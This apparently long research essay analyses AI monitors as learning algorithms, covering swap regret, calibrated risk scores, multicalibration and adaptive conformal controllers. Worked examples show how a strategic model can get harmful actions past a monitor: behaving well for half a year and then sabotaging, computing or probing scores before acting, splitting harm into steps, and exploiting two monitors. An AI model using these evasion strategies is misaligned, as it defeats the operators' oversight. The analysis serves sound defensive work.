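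The monitor that always follows the leading total has no external regret at the end of this year, because it has earned 0 and playing only Mid or only Right would also have earned 0. Its swap regret is 490,000, because playing Mid wherever it played Right would have earned 1 unit in each of those rounds.

A model can fix this schedule in advance, without reacting to the monitor, and the same schedule works against any mean-based algorithm. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, traces the idea to 2018 research on auctions, in which a seller extracts the full surplus from a buyer who bids with a mean-based algorithm. Finding the best schedule is harder. Deng and colleagues recast it as a problem of steering the learner's running totals, but left it unsolved.

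### Allow, review or block

The payoffs in that table make little sense for a monitor, since the model gains from a harmful action only under one particular response. But a milder version of the problem arises with quite ordinary numbers. Suppose reviewing an action costs 0.1 units and reviewers miss 40% of harmful actions. Blocking always works, but blocking a harmless action costs 0.6 units. The monitor's expected losses are:

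| | Allow | Review | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless action** | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Harmful action** | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The model again gains 1 unit from each harmful action that gets through. If it commits to a fixed share of harmful actions, the monitor allows every action when that share is at most one in six, reviews every action when it is above one in six and up to a half, and blocks every action when it is higher. The model does best by choosing a half, at which reviewers miss 0.2 harmful actions per round, or 200,000 in a year.

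The model does better if it is harmless for the first half of the year and harmful for the second. At the halfway point, allowing has lost nothing, while reviewing would have lost 50,000 units and blocking 300,000. The monitor therefore still allows the first 100,000 harmful actions. It reviews the remaining 400,000, because blocking's total loss stays above reviewing's until the last day of the year. The model gets 260,000 harmful actions through, 100,000 that the monitor allows and 160,000 that the reviewers miss. With Hedge, the total is within a few hundred of this figure.

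External regret again does not reveal the problem, because the monitor loses 300,000 units, the same as if it had reviewed everything or blocked everything. Its swap regret is 200,000 units, because it would have lost nothing in the rounds it reviewed if it had blocked instead.

The sabotage here is extensive, with half of all actions harmful, and the extra gain is 30%. This is less alarming than the results in Deng and colleagues' table, but the mechanism is plausible. A long record of good behaviour makes blocking look like a poor choice, and the monitor keeps relying on that record after it no longer applies.

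### Why low swap regret closes the gap

Deng and colleagues show that if the learner has low swap regret, the opponent's total payoff is at most its Stackelberg value times $T$, plus a term that grows more slowly than $T$. The proof groups the rounds by the monitor's action. In the rounds where the monitor chose review, the model took some mix of actions, and low swap regret means that review was close to the best response to that mix. By definition, the model can't average more than its Stackelberg value with a mix to which the monitor responds optimally. The same reasoning applies to the rounds where the monitor allowed and to those where it blocked, so the bound holds for the whole year.

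Hartline describes the difference in terms of stale and fresh data. A mean-based monitor that switches from allowing to reviewing still evaluates blocking by its total since January. A monitor with low swap regret keeps a separate record for the rounds in which it reviews. In the example, nearly all the actions in that record are harmful, so the monitor soon switches to blocking, and the model gets little more than its first 100,000 harmful actions through.

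Low swap regret is also necessary for a guarantee that holds in every game. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that if an algorithm has swap regret $R$ on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an opponent playing against the algorithm gets $R/2$ more than its Stackelberg total. Their construction chooses payoffs to exploit the algorithm's weakness and gives the opponent $2^N$ actions when the learner has $N$, which is 1,024 for a monitor with ten thresholds. An operator who knows roughly what a model could gain may face a much more benign game.

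These theorems assume that every round is the same game. If one early action changes what is possible later, low swap regret does not protect the monitor. In the earlier example of the account on an uncovered server, the monitor's swap regret is just 0.99 units, the same as its external regret.

### Turning Hedge into an algorithm with low swap regret

*From External to Internal Regret* (Blum and Mansour, 2007) introduced a construction that turns any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret. A monitor can also get low swap regret by making calibrated forecasts and acting on them. With $N$ thresholds, Blum and Mansour's construction works as follows.

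1. Run $N$ copies of Hedge, one for each threshold. The task of copy $i$ is to find the best replacement for threshold $i$.
2. When the model acts, each copy $i$ proposes a probability $q_{ij}$ for every threshold $j$.
3. Find probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ such that $p_j = \sum_i p_i q_{ij}$ for every $j$, and draw the threshold from them.
4. On learning what each threshold would have lost, pass these losses to every copy, multiplied by $p_i$ for copy $i$.

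Under the condition in step 3, drawing a threshold directly from the probabilities $p$ is equivalent to using $p$ to draw a copy and then drawing the threshold from that copy's distribution. Suitable probabilities always exist because they are the stationary distribution of the Markov chain with transition probabilities $q_{ij}$, meaning the long-run share of time the chain spends in each state.

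Because the procedures are equivalent, the losses of the $N$ copies add up to the monitor's own expected loss. Copy $i$ has low external regret on losses weighted by the monitor's probability of using threshold $i$, so no single replacement for threshold $i$ would have done much better in the rounds where the monitor used it. The monitor's swap regret is therefore at most the sum of the copies' external regrets.

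That sum is smaller than $N$ times the regret of a single Hedge, because the copies share each round's loss. If they all use learning rate $\eta$, the sum is at most $N \ln N/\eta + \eta T/8$, and the best $\eta$ gives $\sqrt{TN \ln N/2}$. For ten thresholds and a million rounds, this is about 3,393 units, compared with 1,073 for external regret. Swap regret per round takes about 1,150 years to fall below one in 10,000. Blum and Mansour also prove that an adaptive adversary can force swap regret of order $\sqrt{TN}$, so most of the increase over external regret is unavoidable. If the monitor sees only the loss of the threshold it used, their upper bound rises to order $N\sqrt{NT\log N}$.

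The number of options affects the swap regret bound far more than it affects the bound for Hedge, which contains only the logarithm of that number. With ten million candidate rules, the swap regret bound for a year is about nine times the largest loss possible in that year. In 2023 two groups independently found algorithms that avoid this dependence. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces one of them, TreeSwap, which runs external-regret algorithms on $d$ time scales and plays an even mix of their choices. The slowest algorithm updates only a few times in the whole game, and the fastest after every round. If the underlying algorithm needs $M$ rounds to reduce external regret to $\epsilon$ per round, TreeSwap needs $M^d$ rounds to reduce swap regret to $\epsilon + 1/d$ per round.

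The number of rules affects the required number of rounds only through $M$, and so only through its logarithm, but the exponent $d$ makes that requirement grow extremely fast as the target regret shrinks. With ten million rules, Blum and Mansour's construction needs about 320 million rounds to bring swap regret down to half a unit per round, and TreeSwap needs about 25 million. For a tenth of a unit, the older method needs about 8 billion rounds and TreeSwap more than $10^{53}$. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) gives an equivalent algorithm. Both it and the TreeSwap paper prove that this kind of exponential growth is unavoidable unless the number of rounds is roughly as large as the older method requires. A monitor for rare harms needs regret per round far below a tenth of a unit, so for this purpose these algorithms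 are only of theoretical interest.

### What a monitor with ten thresholds gains

Limiting a model to its Stackelberg value is useful only if that value is low. In the running example, the value was 10,000 harmful actions a year for a monitor with two thresholds, 100 times as many as in the original scenario. No learning algorithm can improve on this, because the monitor is responding correctly to its own losses, which count one missed harmful action as much as 100 alarms.

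Adding better thresholds helps surprisingly little. Suppose the monitor can also use a threshold that catches 80% of harmful actions, however many there are, and raises 920 false alarms a year. The model can then make 4.8% of its actions harmful before flagging everything gives the monitor a lower loss. A fifth of these harmful actions, about 9,600 a year, get through. Reducing the loss from each alarm to 0.001 units would help much more, lowering the ceiling from 10,000 to 1,000.

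In this example, plain Hedge already provides nearly all the available protection. The strictest threshold loses 10,000 units a year whatever the model does, and Hedge loses at most 1,073 more than the best of the ten thresholds. Each harmful action that gets through adds a full unit to the monitor's loss, so the model can get at most 11,073 through, whatever strategy it uses. Switching to an algorithm with low swap regret might at best lower that figure to about 9,600, a reduction of about 1,500, but that algorithm's own error term is 3,393. The switch is therefore not worth making for a monitor whose alarms always work and add little loss.

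That argument depends on the monitor's loss including everything the model gains. It fails when something valuable to the model adds little to the monitor's loss, and the swap regret guarantee becomes very weak then too. Hartline gives an example that fits a monitor choosing between allowing and flagging. One kind of action is worth 1 unit to the model if the monitor allows it, but the monitor gains only $\epsilon$ by flagging it. The action might send out a fragment of customer data whose loss the operator has set too low.

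The model's Stackelberg value in this game is 0, because a monitor that responds optimally always flags the action. But a monitor with swap regret of $R$ over the year may allow it $R/\epsilon$ times. Hedge actually reaches counts this large. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and the model repeats the action all year, Hedge allows it about 29,000 times while accumulating only 294 units of regret. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, Hedge allows it about 256,000 times. With two choices, Hedge has low swap regret, so the theorem applies and the model's gain per round tends to zero, but this takes far longer than a year.

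### Private information and actions in several steps

A monitor often has information the model lacks, such as which files are decoys. Game theorists call a game with this kind of private information Bayesian. Mansour and colleagues show that if the monitor runs a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each case, such as one for decoys and one for real files, an opponent can still get more than its Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to $T$. The model acts without this information, so its expected payoff depends on the monitor's plan for all the cases, but each algorithm limits swap regret only within its own case.

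Swap regret is hard even to define for such plans. Suppose a monitor has one rule for file commands and another for network requests, and is strict about each with probability one half. It could always be strict about both or neither, or it could always be strict about exactly one. The instruction "whenever you are strict about both, relax about files" would change its behaviour only in the first case. The same ambiguity arises when the monitor's plan covers every step of a multi-step session.

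Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, resolve this by defining profile swap regret. They average the two players' joint behaviour over all rounds, consider every way of splitting that average into parts in which each player uses one fixed mix, and take the split that gives the learner the least regret. Keeping this regret low is necessary and sufficient to hold an opponent to its Stackelberg value. They also give efficient algorithms that limit the opponent's extra gain to order $\sqrt{dT}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the game and grows with the number of situations the plan must cover.

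Calculating profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do it in general. An operator could run one of these algorithms and rely on the theorem, but could not routinely calculate a different monitor's profile swap regret from its logs.

### Several monitors at once

An operator may use two monitors, perhaps one from the model's developer and one from an outside vendor. Even if each has low swap regret, a model may be able to exploit the pair. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues prove this with a small game in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026). In each round the opponent picks 0 or 1, and two learners independently try to match it. The opponent gains 1 unit whenever the learners' choices differ. A model might similarly gain from disagreement between monitors if it triggers a slow manual process and the model's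 users want to delay the operator.

Both learners run Blum and Mansour's construction. If the opponent picks at random with fixed odds, chance runs of 0s or 1s push both learners towards the same choice, so they differ in less than half of the rounds. If it alternates strictly between 0 and 1, neither learner has much reason to favour one number, and they differ almost exactly half the time. The opponent therefore gains by following a pattern. Low swap regret prevents this when there is only one learner. Collina and colleagues prove a gap of only about 12 units per million rounds, but a rough calculation for their algorithm suggests the actual gap is around 14,000.

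Having several learners can also work against the opponent. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two no-regret learners settle on a pair of choices that gives the opponent a payoff of 0, although the opponent's Stackelberg value is 1. With more than one monitor, the Stackelberg value is neither a lower nor an upper bound on what the model can get.

Collina and colleagues also construct algorithms that restore the protection. The learners share a record of how far past play has departed from a target set of outcomes. In each round, they all use this record to set up the same auxiliary game, compute a Nash equilibrium of it (a combination of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone), and play their own parts in that equilibrium. After $T$ rounds, average play is within $\sqrt{2/T}$ of the target set, which is 0.0014 after a million rounds.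 With one further modification, the opponent does best in the long run by keeping to a fixed mix of actions.

No one knows an efficient method for computing Nash equilibria in large games, and most complexity theorists believe none exists. Collina and colleagues prove that any efficient algorithms that gave several independent learners both low external regret and joint protection in every game would also yield an efficient method for finding approximate Nash equilibria. For two monitors with three choices each, the computation is small enough not to matter. A greater practical obstacle may be that each monitor has to know the other's losses and both have to follow the same protocol, which competing vendors may not agree to.

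If one operator controls both monitors, a simpler solution is to have them share a secret source of random numbers and act as a single learner that chooses a pair of thresholds. This restores the guarantee for one learner, but that learner has more options. If each monitor has ten thresholds, there are 100 pairs, which raises the bound on swap regret for the year from 3,393 units to about 15,200.

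## What a calibrated risk score guarantees

An algorithm with low swap regret learns which threshold to use for one set of losses. A monitor can instead give each action a risk score, the probability that the action is harmful, and let the operator decide which scores trigger an alarm. In the running example, the operator should flag every score above 1%, the point where flagging and not flagging have the same expected loss. This works only if the operator can treat the scores as actual probabilities.

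Scores are calibrated if about 7% of the actions scored at 7% turn out to be harmful, and likewise for every other score. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, use the standard measure of how far a forecaster falls short of this. If the monitor gives the score $p$ to $n_T(p)$ actions, and $m_T(p)$ of them are harmful, the calibration error is

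$$\text{calerr}(T) = \sum_{p} \big|\, m_T(p) - p \cdot n_T(p) \,\big|.$$

Suppose a monitor used only three scores over the year:

| Score | Actions | Harmful actions predicted | Harmful actions observed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 989,000 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The calibration error is 50. Gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, so the overestimate at 10% doesn't offset the underestimates at the lower scores.

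### Why the score has to be random

If the monitor computes its score by a fixed rule that the model can also run, the model can do harm whenever the score is below 50% and behave well otherwise. Every round then adds at least half a unit to the calibration error, for a total of at least 500,000 over the year. Every deterministic forecaster has a sequence of outcomes that defeats it in this way. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2022) traces this result to papers that Dawid and Oakes published in 1985.

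To get harmful actions through, a model would use a lower cut-off. Suppose the operator flags every score of 1% or more, and the model does harm exactly when the score is below 1%. Each round then adds at least 0.99 to the calibration error if the score is below 1%, and at least 0.01 otherwise. The monitor's best option is to score every action at 1%, which limits the error to 10,000 and flags every action.

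Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster that draws its scores at random can be calibrated against every sequence. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several editors rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report. Hart's own proof, from 1995, goes as follows.

1. Allow only $N$ evenly spaced scores, so that the monitor and the model play a finite game.
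2. Imagine that the monitor knows the model's strategy. It can then work out the probability of harm in each round and announce that probability, rounded to the nearest allowed score. Rounding adds at most $1/(2N)$ per round to the calibration error. Chance adds some more, because the number of harmful actions among $n$ actions with the same score typically differs from its expected value by up to $\sqrt{n}/2$. Over all $N$ scores, this comes to at most $\sqrt{NT}/2$.
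3. Apply the minimax theorem. In a finite game where both players may randomise, a player who has a good reply to each of the opponent's strategies also has one random strategy that does equally well against all of them. The monitor therefore doesn't need to know the model's strategy after all.

With a million rounds and 100 scores, rounding and chance each add at most 5,000 to the expected calibration error, so the total is at most 10,000. In general, the best $N$ is of order $T^{1/3}$, which gives an error of order $T^{2/3}$.

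The minimax theorem shows that a suitable strategy exists but does not provide one. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an explicit procedure that would fit in a few lines of code.

1. Fix a grid of scores, such as 0, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. For each one, keep track of how far the observed frequency of harm lies above or below the score.
2. If the frequency matches the score exactly somewhere on the grid, use that score.
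3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring scores where harm has been too frequent at the lower one and too rare at the higher one. Such a pair always exists, since harm can't be too rare at a score of 0 or too frequent at a score of 100%.
4. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to their errors.

Suppose 1.4% of the actions scored at 1% have been harmful, and so have 1.4% of those scored at 2%. The harm rate is 0.4 points above the first score and 0.6 points below the second, so the procedure scores the next action at 1% with probability 0.6 and at 2% with probability 0.4. A harmful action increases the calibration error if it is scored at 1% and reduces it if it is scored at 2%, while a harmless action does the opposite. With these probabilities, the expected increase and reduction cancel whatever the model does, up to an amount that depends on the spacing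 between possible scores. In the long run, the calibration error per round is at most half that spacing, or 0.5 percentage points here. Like Hedge, the procedure requires a record of whether each action was harmful, including those the monitor allowed.

### When the model can work out the score

All these results assume that the model chooses its action without seeing the score drawn for that action. Dai and Fishelson's adversary may use all past scores and outcomes, but not the current score. Monitoring seems at first to meet this condition automatically, because the model acts before the monitor scores the action.

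The condition is easy to break without noticing. If the score is a fixed function of the action, a model with access to the monitor, or to a good enough copy, can compute the score before it acts. Secret randomness doesn't help if the model can propose an action, see whether it passes, and withdraw it if it doesn't. Some harm also takes several steps. Compressing a folder of customer records may be harmful only if the model later uploads the archive, and by then the model knows that the first step passed. The outcome for the first step therefore depends on its score, which violates the theorem's condition.

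Even when the condition holds, a model that can run Foster and Hart's procedure on the monitor's logs can work out every score to within one percentage point, because the procedure randomises only between neighbouring scores. The calibration guarantee still holds, since it allows the model to know the probability of each score as long as it can't see which one is drawn. But whenever both possible scores are below the alarm threshold, the model can tell in advance that its action will pass. The monitor's only protection is that harm done at those scores is recorded and raises later scores.

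A deterministic monitor can satisfy a weaker requirement, smooth calibration, even against a model that sees every score. Smooth calibration groups nearby scores together, so that too many harmful actions at 29.99% can offset too few at 30.01%. The algorithm in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (2024) finds two neighbouring scores on a grid with errors in opposite directions and announces either one. It then records the outcome under whichever of the two scores has its error reduced by that outcome. The recorded scores stay almost perfectly calibrated, and each announced score is at most one grid step from the recorded one. Over a million rounds, the operator could make the announced scores perfectly calibrated by changing them by at most 2,001 in total, on a scale where each score is between 0 and 1.

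Smooth calibration is of little use to an operator with a sharp threshold. Suppose the monitor scores one action in a hundred at 0.999% and all the others at 1.001%, and the operator flags everything above 1%. A model that sees the scores does harm exactly when the score is 0.999%. Over the year, 10,000 harmful actions pass, and all 990,000 alarms are false. The operator loses 19,900 units, about twice the loss from flagging everything. The ordinary calibration error is about 19,800, but the smooth calibration error is only about 10, because the two scores are nearly equal and 1% of all actions are harmful.

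Foster and Hart therefore pair smooth calibration with decisions that change gradually with the score. The operator could raise the probability of an alarm steadily from 0 at a score of 0.5% to 1 at a score of 1.5%. Scores of 0.999% and 1.001% would then both lead to an alarm about half the time, so the model would gain almost nothing by knowing which one was coming. This moves the randomness from the score to the decision, which the model must still be unable to predict. If the model can predict both, neither kind of calibration protects the monitor.

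### How fast calibration error can shrink

These are the best known rates, with the values they give for a million rounds if one ignores constants and logarithms:

| Requirement | Upper bound | Lower bound | Upper and lower bound for a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | $T^{0.6629}$ | $T^{0.5439}$ | 9,500 and 1,800 |
| Smooth calibration | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 |
| Calibration on many subgroups at once | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |

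For more than two decades, the best known rate for ordinary calibration was $T^{2/3}$. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) first improved on it in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, but did not calculate by how much. Dai and Fishelson obtained an explicit exponent of 0.6629 in October 2026. Both proofs rely on the minimax theorem and so don't provide a usable algorithm. In July 2026, Zhang supplied one in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, with an exponent just below 2/3. Theorists call it efficient because its running time is polynomial, growing as $T^{7/2}\log T$, but a million rounds would take about $2 \times 10^{22}$ steps, or about 230 days at $10^{15}$ steps a second.

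These algorithms beat $T^{2/3}$ in a way that should concern an operator. Hart's forecaster announces the true probability, up to rounding, but the forecaster of Dagan and colleagues sometimes announces a wrong probability by design. For example, if more than 30% of the actions scored at 30% have been harmful, and the current action has a 20% chance of being harmful, scoring it at 30% tends to bring the share of harmful actions at that score closer to 30%.

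Dagan and colleagues study a board game to work out how much error the forecaster can cancel in this way. One player points to an empty cell in a row, and the other puts a plus or minus sign there and may erase minus signs to its left and plus signs to its right. The signs stand for errors the forecaster has not yet cancelled, so a strategy that leaves few signs gives a low calibration error. The game also yields their lower bound of order $T^{0.5439}$, which holds even against an oblivious adversary.

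*A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) settled the growth rate of smooth calibration error in November 2026. Fair coin flips are too easy for the forecaster, which can offset past errors by adjusting its forecasts slightly. The paper's adversary counters this by shifting the odds in the direction of the accumulated error. Every forecaster then has a smooth calibration error of at least $9\sqrt{T}/155$ over $T$ rounds, or about 58 over a million rounds.

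### Acting on a calibrated score

Calibration lets people with different losses use the same score. One operator may lose 0.01 units per alarm and flag everything that scores above 1%, while another loses 0.1 units and flags only what scores above 10%. Neither has to tell the monitor's developer their losses, and both have low swap regret.

To see why, take all the actions with a score of $p$. The operator treats $p$ as the true probability of harm and picks the option with the lowest expected loss. If exactly a share $p$ of these actions are harmful, each option's average loss on them is what the operator calculated, so no other option would have done better. If the number of harmful actions is off by some gap, each option's total loss is off by at most that gap, because losses lie between 0 and 1. The comparison between two options is then off by at most twice the gap. Adding up over all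 scores gives

$$\text{swap regret} \;\le\; 2 \times \text{calibration error}.$$

Scores are perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody who trusts them has any swap regret. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this fact to define calibration error in terms of decisions. Low swap regret limits a strategic model to roughly its Stackelberg value, provided every round is the same game.

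A calibrated score also makes it easier to replace one monitor with another. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was not calibrated, so the purchasing team had learned to order more than it predicted. When the retailer switched to a more accurate and calibrated model, it lost money until the team stopped adjusting the forecasts upward. An operator who has tuned alarm thresholds to one monitor's quirks could make the same mistake after an upgrade.

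Calibration is stricter than good decisions require. In the table of three scores, the observed frequencies of harm were about 0.001%, 0.2% and 7%. Each is on the same side of 1% as its score, so an operator who knew these frequencies would flag the same 1,000 actions, and the calibration error of 50 does not reduce this operator's payoff. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure miscalibration by the most that any decision-maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 could lose because of it. They give an algorithm that keeps this loss to order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ over $T$ rounds. The lower bound rules out that rate for calibration error itself. For a million rounds, however, $\sqrt{T}\log T$ is about 13,800, ignoring constants, so the better rate brings no clear gain at this scale.

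Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, explain that scores only have to be right on average over each range that leads to the same decision. An operator who flags everything above 1% treats scores of 2% and 3% alike, so if harm is more frequent than predicted at 2%, less frequent harm than predicted at 3% can offset it. A forecaster who doesn't know the operators' losses can aim to be right on average over every possible range at once, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of ranges.

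However, this relaxation can miss harm concentrated at particular scores. Suppose scores of 0.2% and 0.9% both lead the operator to allow the action, but most of the missed harm comes from actions scored 0.9%. Swap regret replaces every "allow" with the same alternative. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) uses a stronger notion of regret in which the replacement may depend on the score, so the operator could flag the actions at 0.9% and still allow the rest. Ordinary calibration and Hu and Wu's measure both limit this stronger regret too.

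A single probability of harm may not be enough for an operator who wants to treat data theft and sabotage differently. The monitor then has to forecast a probability for each. The possible forecasts form a square, and each of the operator's options is best in some polygon within it. In *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret*, Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues (2026) cut these polygons into triangles. The number of triangles needed is proportional to the number of options, $k$. The monitor can keep its errors small on every triangle on a grid because there are few enough of them. Every operator with $k$ options then has swap regret of order $\sqrt{kT\log T}$ over $T$ rounds, which is about 6,400 for three options and a million rounds. The best earlier method had a bound of order $kT^{5/8}$, up to logarithms, and a running time exponential in $T$. With many types of harm,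 Rivkin and colleagues can still get a rate of $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms, but the computation takes far longer.

An operator who buys a monitor will find it hard to check its calibration from logs. If scores have many decimal places, almost every score occurs only once, so with hindsight one could replace each with 0 or 1 according to what happened. In an example from Bairaktari and colleagues, a decision-maker who relies on a perfectly calibrated forecaster appears, by comparison with these replacements, to lose at least 1/9 of a unit per round, however many rounds there are. They propose that operators round scores to a coarser scale before acting on them, which makes the resulting swap regret possible to estimate. Rare harm also adds noise. If the 100 harmful actions in the running example were spread evenly over ten scores, even a perfectly calibrated monitor would show a calibration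 error of about 25 by chance.

### Good calibration without any knowledge

Foster and Hart's procedure ignores the action it is scoring and uses only past scores and outcomes, so it would give the same score to a command that lists a directory as to one that deletes it. It is still calibrated in the long run against every model. Foster and Hart suggest that "backcasting" would be a better word for this than "forecasting", since the procedure corrects for past errors rather than predicting anything.

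Other tests have the same weakness. The only fact about calibration that Hart's proof uses is that an informed forecaster, one who knows the true probabilities, would achieve it. If an informed forecaster would pass some other test with 95% probability, and that test runs for a fixed number of rounds with scores on a fixed grid, then the minimax theorem applies again. A forecaster who knows nothing about the actions can pass with at least 95% probability, whatever happens, by choosing its scores at random in a suitable way. An operator therefore can't prove that a monitor is informed if the only evidence is that its scores and outcomes pass a test of this kind. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2022) cites 2003 work by Alvaro Sandroni among the generalisations of the minimax argument.

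It doesn't even take a clever strategy. In the running example, one action in 10,000 is harmful, so a monitor that scores every action at 0.01% predicts 100 harmful actions and observes 100. It is perfectly calibrated and never raises an alarm. Here it is next to a monitor that always gives a score of 0 and one that detects most of the harm but exaggerates the risk:

| Monitor's scores | Calibration error | Harmful actions missed | Total loss |
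|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for every action | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01% for every action | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% for 1,000 actions, 80 of them harmful; 0 for the rest | 140 | 20 | 30 |

The only useful monitor of the three has the worst calibration. Changing its scores of 20% to 8% and its scores of 0 to 0.002% would make it perfectly calibrated without changing any of its decisions. A monitor that gives every action the same score can't be made useful by changing that score. Calibration also doesn't limit the share of harmful actions a monitor misses, which conformal methods try to control.

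The difference can be much larger when harm is common. In the earlier example, the model is harmless for the first half of the year and harmful for the second, and the operator can allow, review or block. Dagan and colleagues note that in a situation like this, a constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated, and so is a forecast of 0% for the first half and 100% for the second. With the constant forecast, the operator reviews everything and lets through 200,000 harmful actions, which is exactly the model's Stackelberg value. With the other forecast, the operator blocks every harmful action. Swap regret is zero in both cases.

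Comparing two monitors on the same actions shows which one is informed, but some measures show it more clearly than others. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Over the year, the base-rate monitor has a total Brier score of about 100, and the repaired version of the monitor that catches 80 harmful actions has a total of about 94. This difference is small, given that the repaired monitor prevents most of the harm. The operator's losses differ much more, at 100 units with the base-rate monitor and 30 with the repaired one.

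Research on U-calibration also uses the base rate as its formal benchmark. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) describes the goal as forecasts that give every decision-maker low regret compared with following any constant forecast. When harm is as rare as in the running example, following a constant forecast of the base rate means allowing everything, so a monitor can meet this standard and still be useless.

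The worst-case bounds on calibration error are too large to exclude any of these monitors. The upper bound, $T^{0.6629}$, is about 9,500 for a million rounds, 95 times the error of a monitor that always gives a score of 0. At the example's pace, the bound would take about 740,000 years to fall below that monitor's rate of one unit per 10,000 rounds. Even the lower bound would take about 590 years, so no algorithm could guarantee a lower rate any sooner. The error of 100 in the table doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the sequences that force a high calibration error contain far more harm. When harm is this rare, the worst-case guarantee implies nothing about how the monitor scores the 100 harmful actions.

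### Calibration within groups of actions

The natural reply is to ask for calibration on many subsets of the actions and not only on the whole year. This is called multicalibration. The operator lists a collection $G$ of groups, where $g(x,p)$ is 1 if an action with features $x$ and score $p$ belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. With $y_t$ equal to 1 if the action in round $t$ is harmful and 0 if not, the multicalibration error is the largest calibration error within any group:

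$$\max_{g \in G} \; \sum_{p} \;\Big|\sum_{t:\,p_t = p} g(x_t, p_t)\,(p_t - y_t)\Big|.$$

Suppose 2,000 of the year's actions read stored passwords, and 60 of them are harmful. The monitor that scores everything at 0.01% predicts 0.2 harmful actions in this group, so its error there is about 60. To be calibrated within the group, it has to raise the group's scores to about 3%, and the operator then flags all 2,000 actions. The alarms add 20 units of loss, and the 40 harmful actions outside the group, which remain undetected, add another 40. The total loss is 60 instead of 100.

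A group can change this operator's decisions only if more than 1% of its actions are harmful and the operator can tell, when an action happens, that it belongs to the group. Plausible candidates are actions that alter logs or permissions, first messages to unfamiliar addresses, and attempts made soon after a block. A group can also be everything a second monitor flags, which forces the first monitor's scores to reflect what the second one detects. If training changes the model over the year, each version needs its own group.

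In theory, the error bound grows slowly with the number of groups. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (January 2026) quotes an upper bound of order $T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log |G|}$, up to logarithms in $T$, so the bound for a million groups is less than four times the bound for a handful. The paper also proves that the exponent of 2/3 is the best possible, using three groups. In its construction, the features of each action reveal the true probability of harm. One group contains the scores that are clearly too high, another those that are clearly too low, and the third those that are about right. For ordinary calibration, a forecaster can beat $T^{2/3}$ by misreporting to cancel old errors, but here that builds up error in one of the first two groups. An honest forecaster builds up random error in the third.

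But the bound adds no information about any group worth flagging. With 100 harmful actions in the year, a group in which more than 1% are harmful has fewer than 10,000 actions. Its calibration error can't exceed its number of actions, so the error is always below $T^{2/3}$, which is 10,000.

If the groups are few and depend only on the features of the action, the operator can do better by running a separate calibration algorithm for each combination of groups. The error then depends on the number of actions with that combination. For 2,000 actions, $T^{0.6629}$ is about 154, which is much less than 10,000 but still more than the 60 harmful actions in the group. Ten overlapping groups may need up to 1,024 separate algorithms.

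In practice, an operator would rely less on these bounds than on measuring calibration within each group, which requires labels. *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (Li and Yang, 2026) studies how much a forecaster can learn about each of many questions, which here could be groups of actions, by pooling the labels from all of them. With 300 groups and 16 labels each, the paper's rough figures give a squared error of about 0.0035 for the component the groups share and up to 0.06 for the component specific to one group. A squared error of 0.06 corresponds to an error of about 25 percentage points, which is far too large to tell whether a group's risk is above or below 1%. If 3% of a group's actions are harmful, a sample of 16 will contain about 0.5 harmful actions on average.

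The model can also adapt to the list of groups by keeping the share of harmful actions in each group at or below 1%. To prevent this, the operator would need groups that still separate harmful actions from harmless ones after the model changes its methods, and finding them is as hard as building a good detector.

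## Controllers that hold the error rate at a target

If 0.01% of actions are harmful, a monitor that scores every action at 0.01% is perfectly calibrated but misses every harmful one. An operator who cares mainly about misses can control their rate directly by setting a target. A controller then tightens the monitor's threshold after each miss and relaxes it while there are none.

The method comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that replaces a single prediction with a set of possible answers, large enough to contain the true one with a chosen frequency such as 90%. The standard version needs future data to resemble past data. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) removes this requirement by making the next set slightly larger whenever the current one misses the true answer, and slightly smaller otherwise. In forecasts of stock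 market volatility, the sets contained the true value close to 90% of the time through the 2008 crisis, while a fixed rule failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) extends the rule from prediction sets to decisions, which is the form a monitor needs.

### The update and its guarantee

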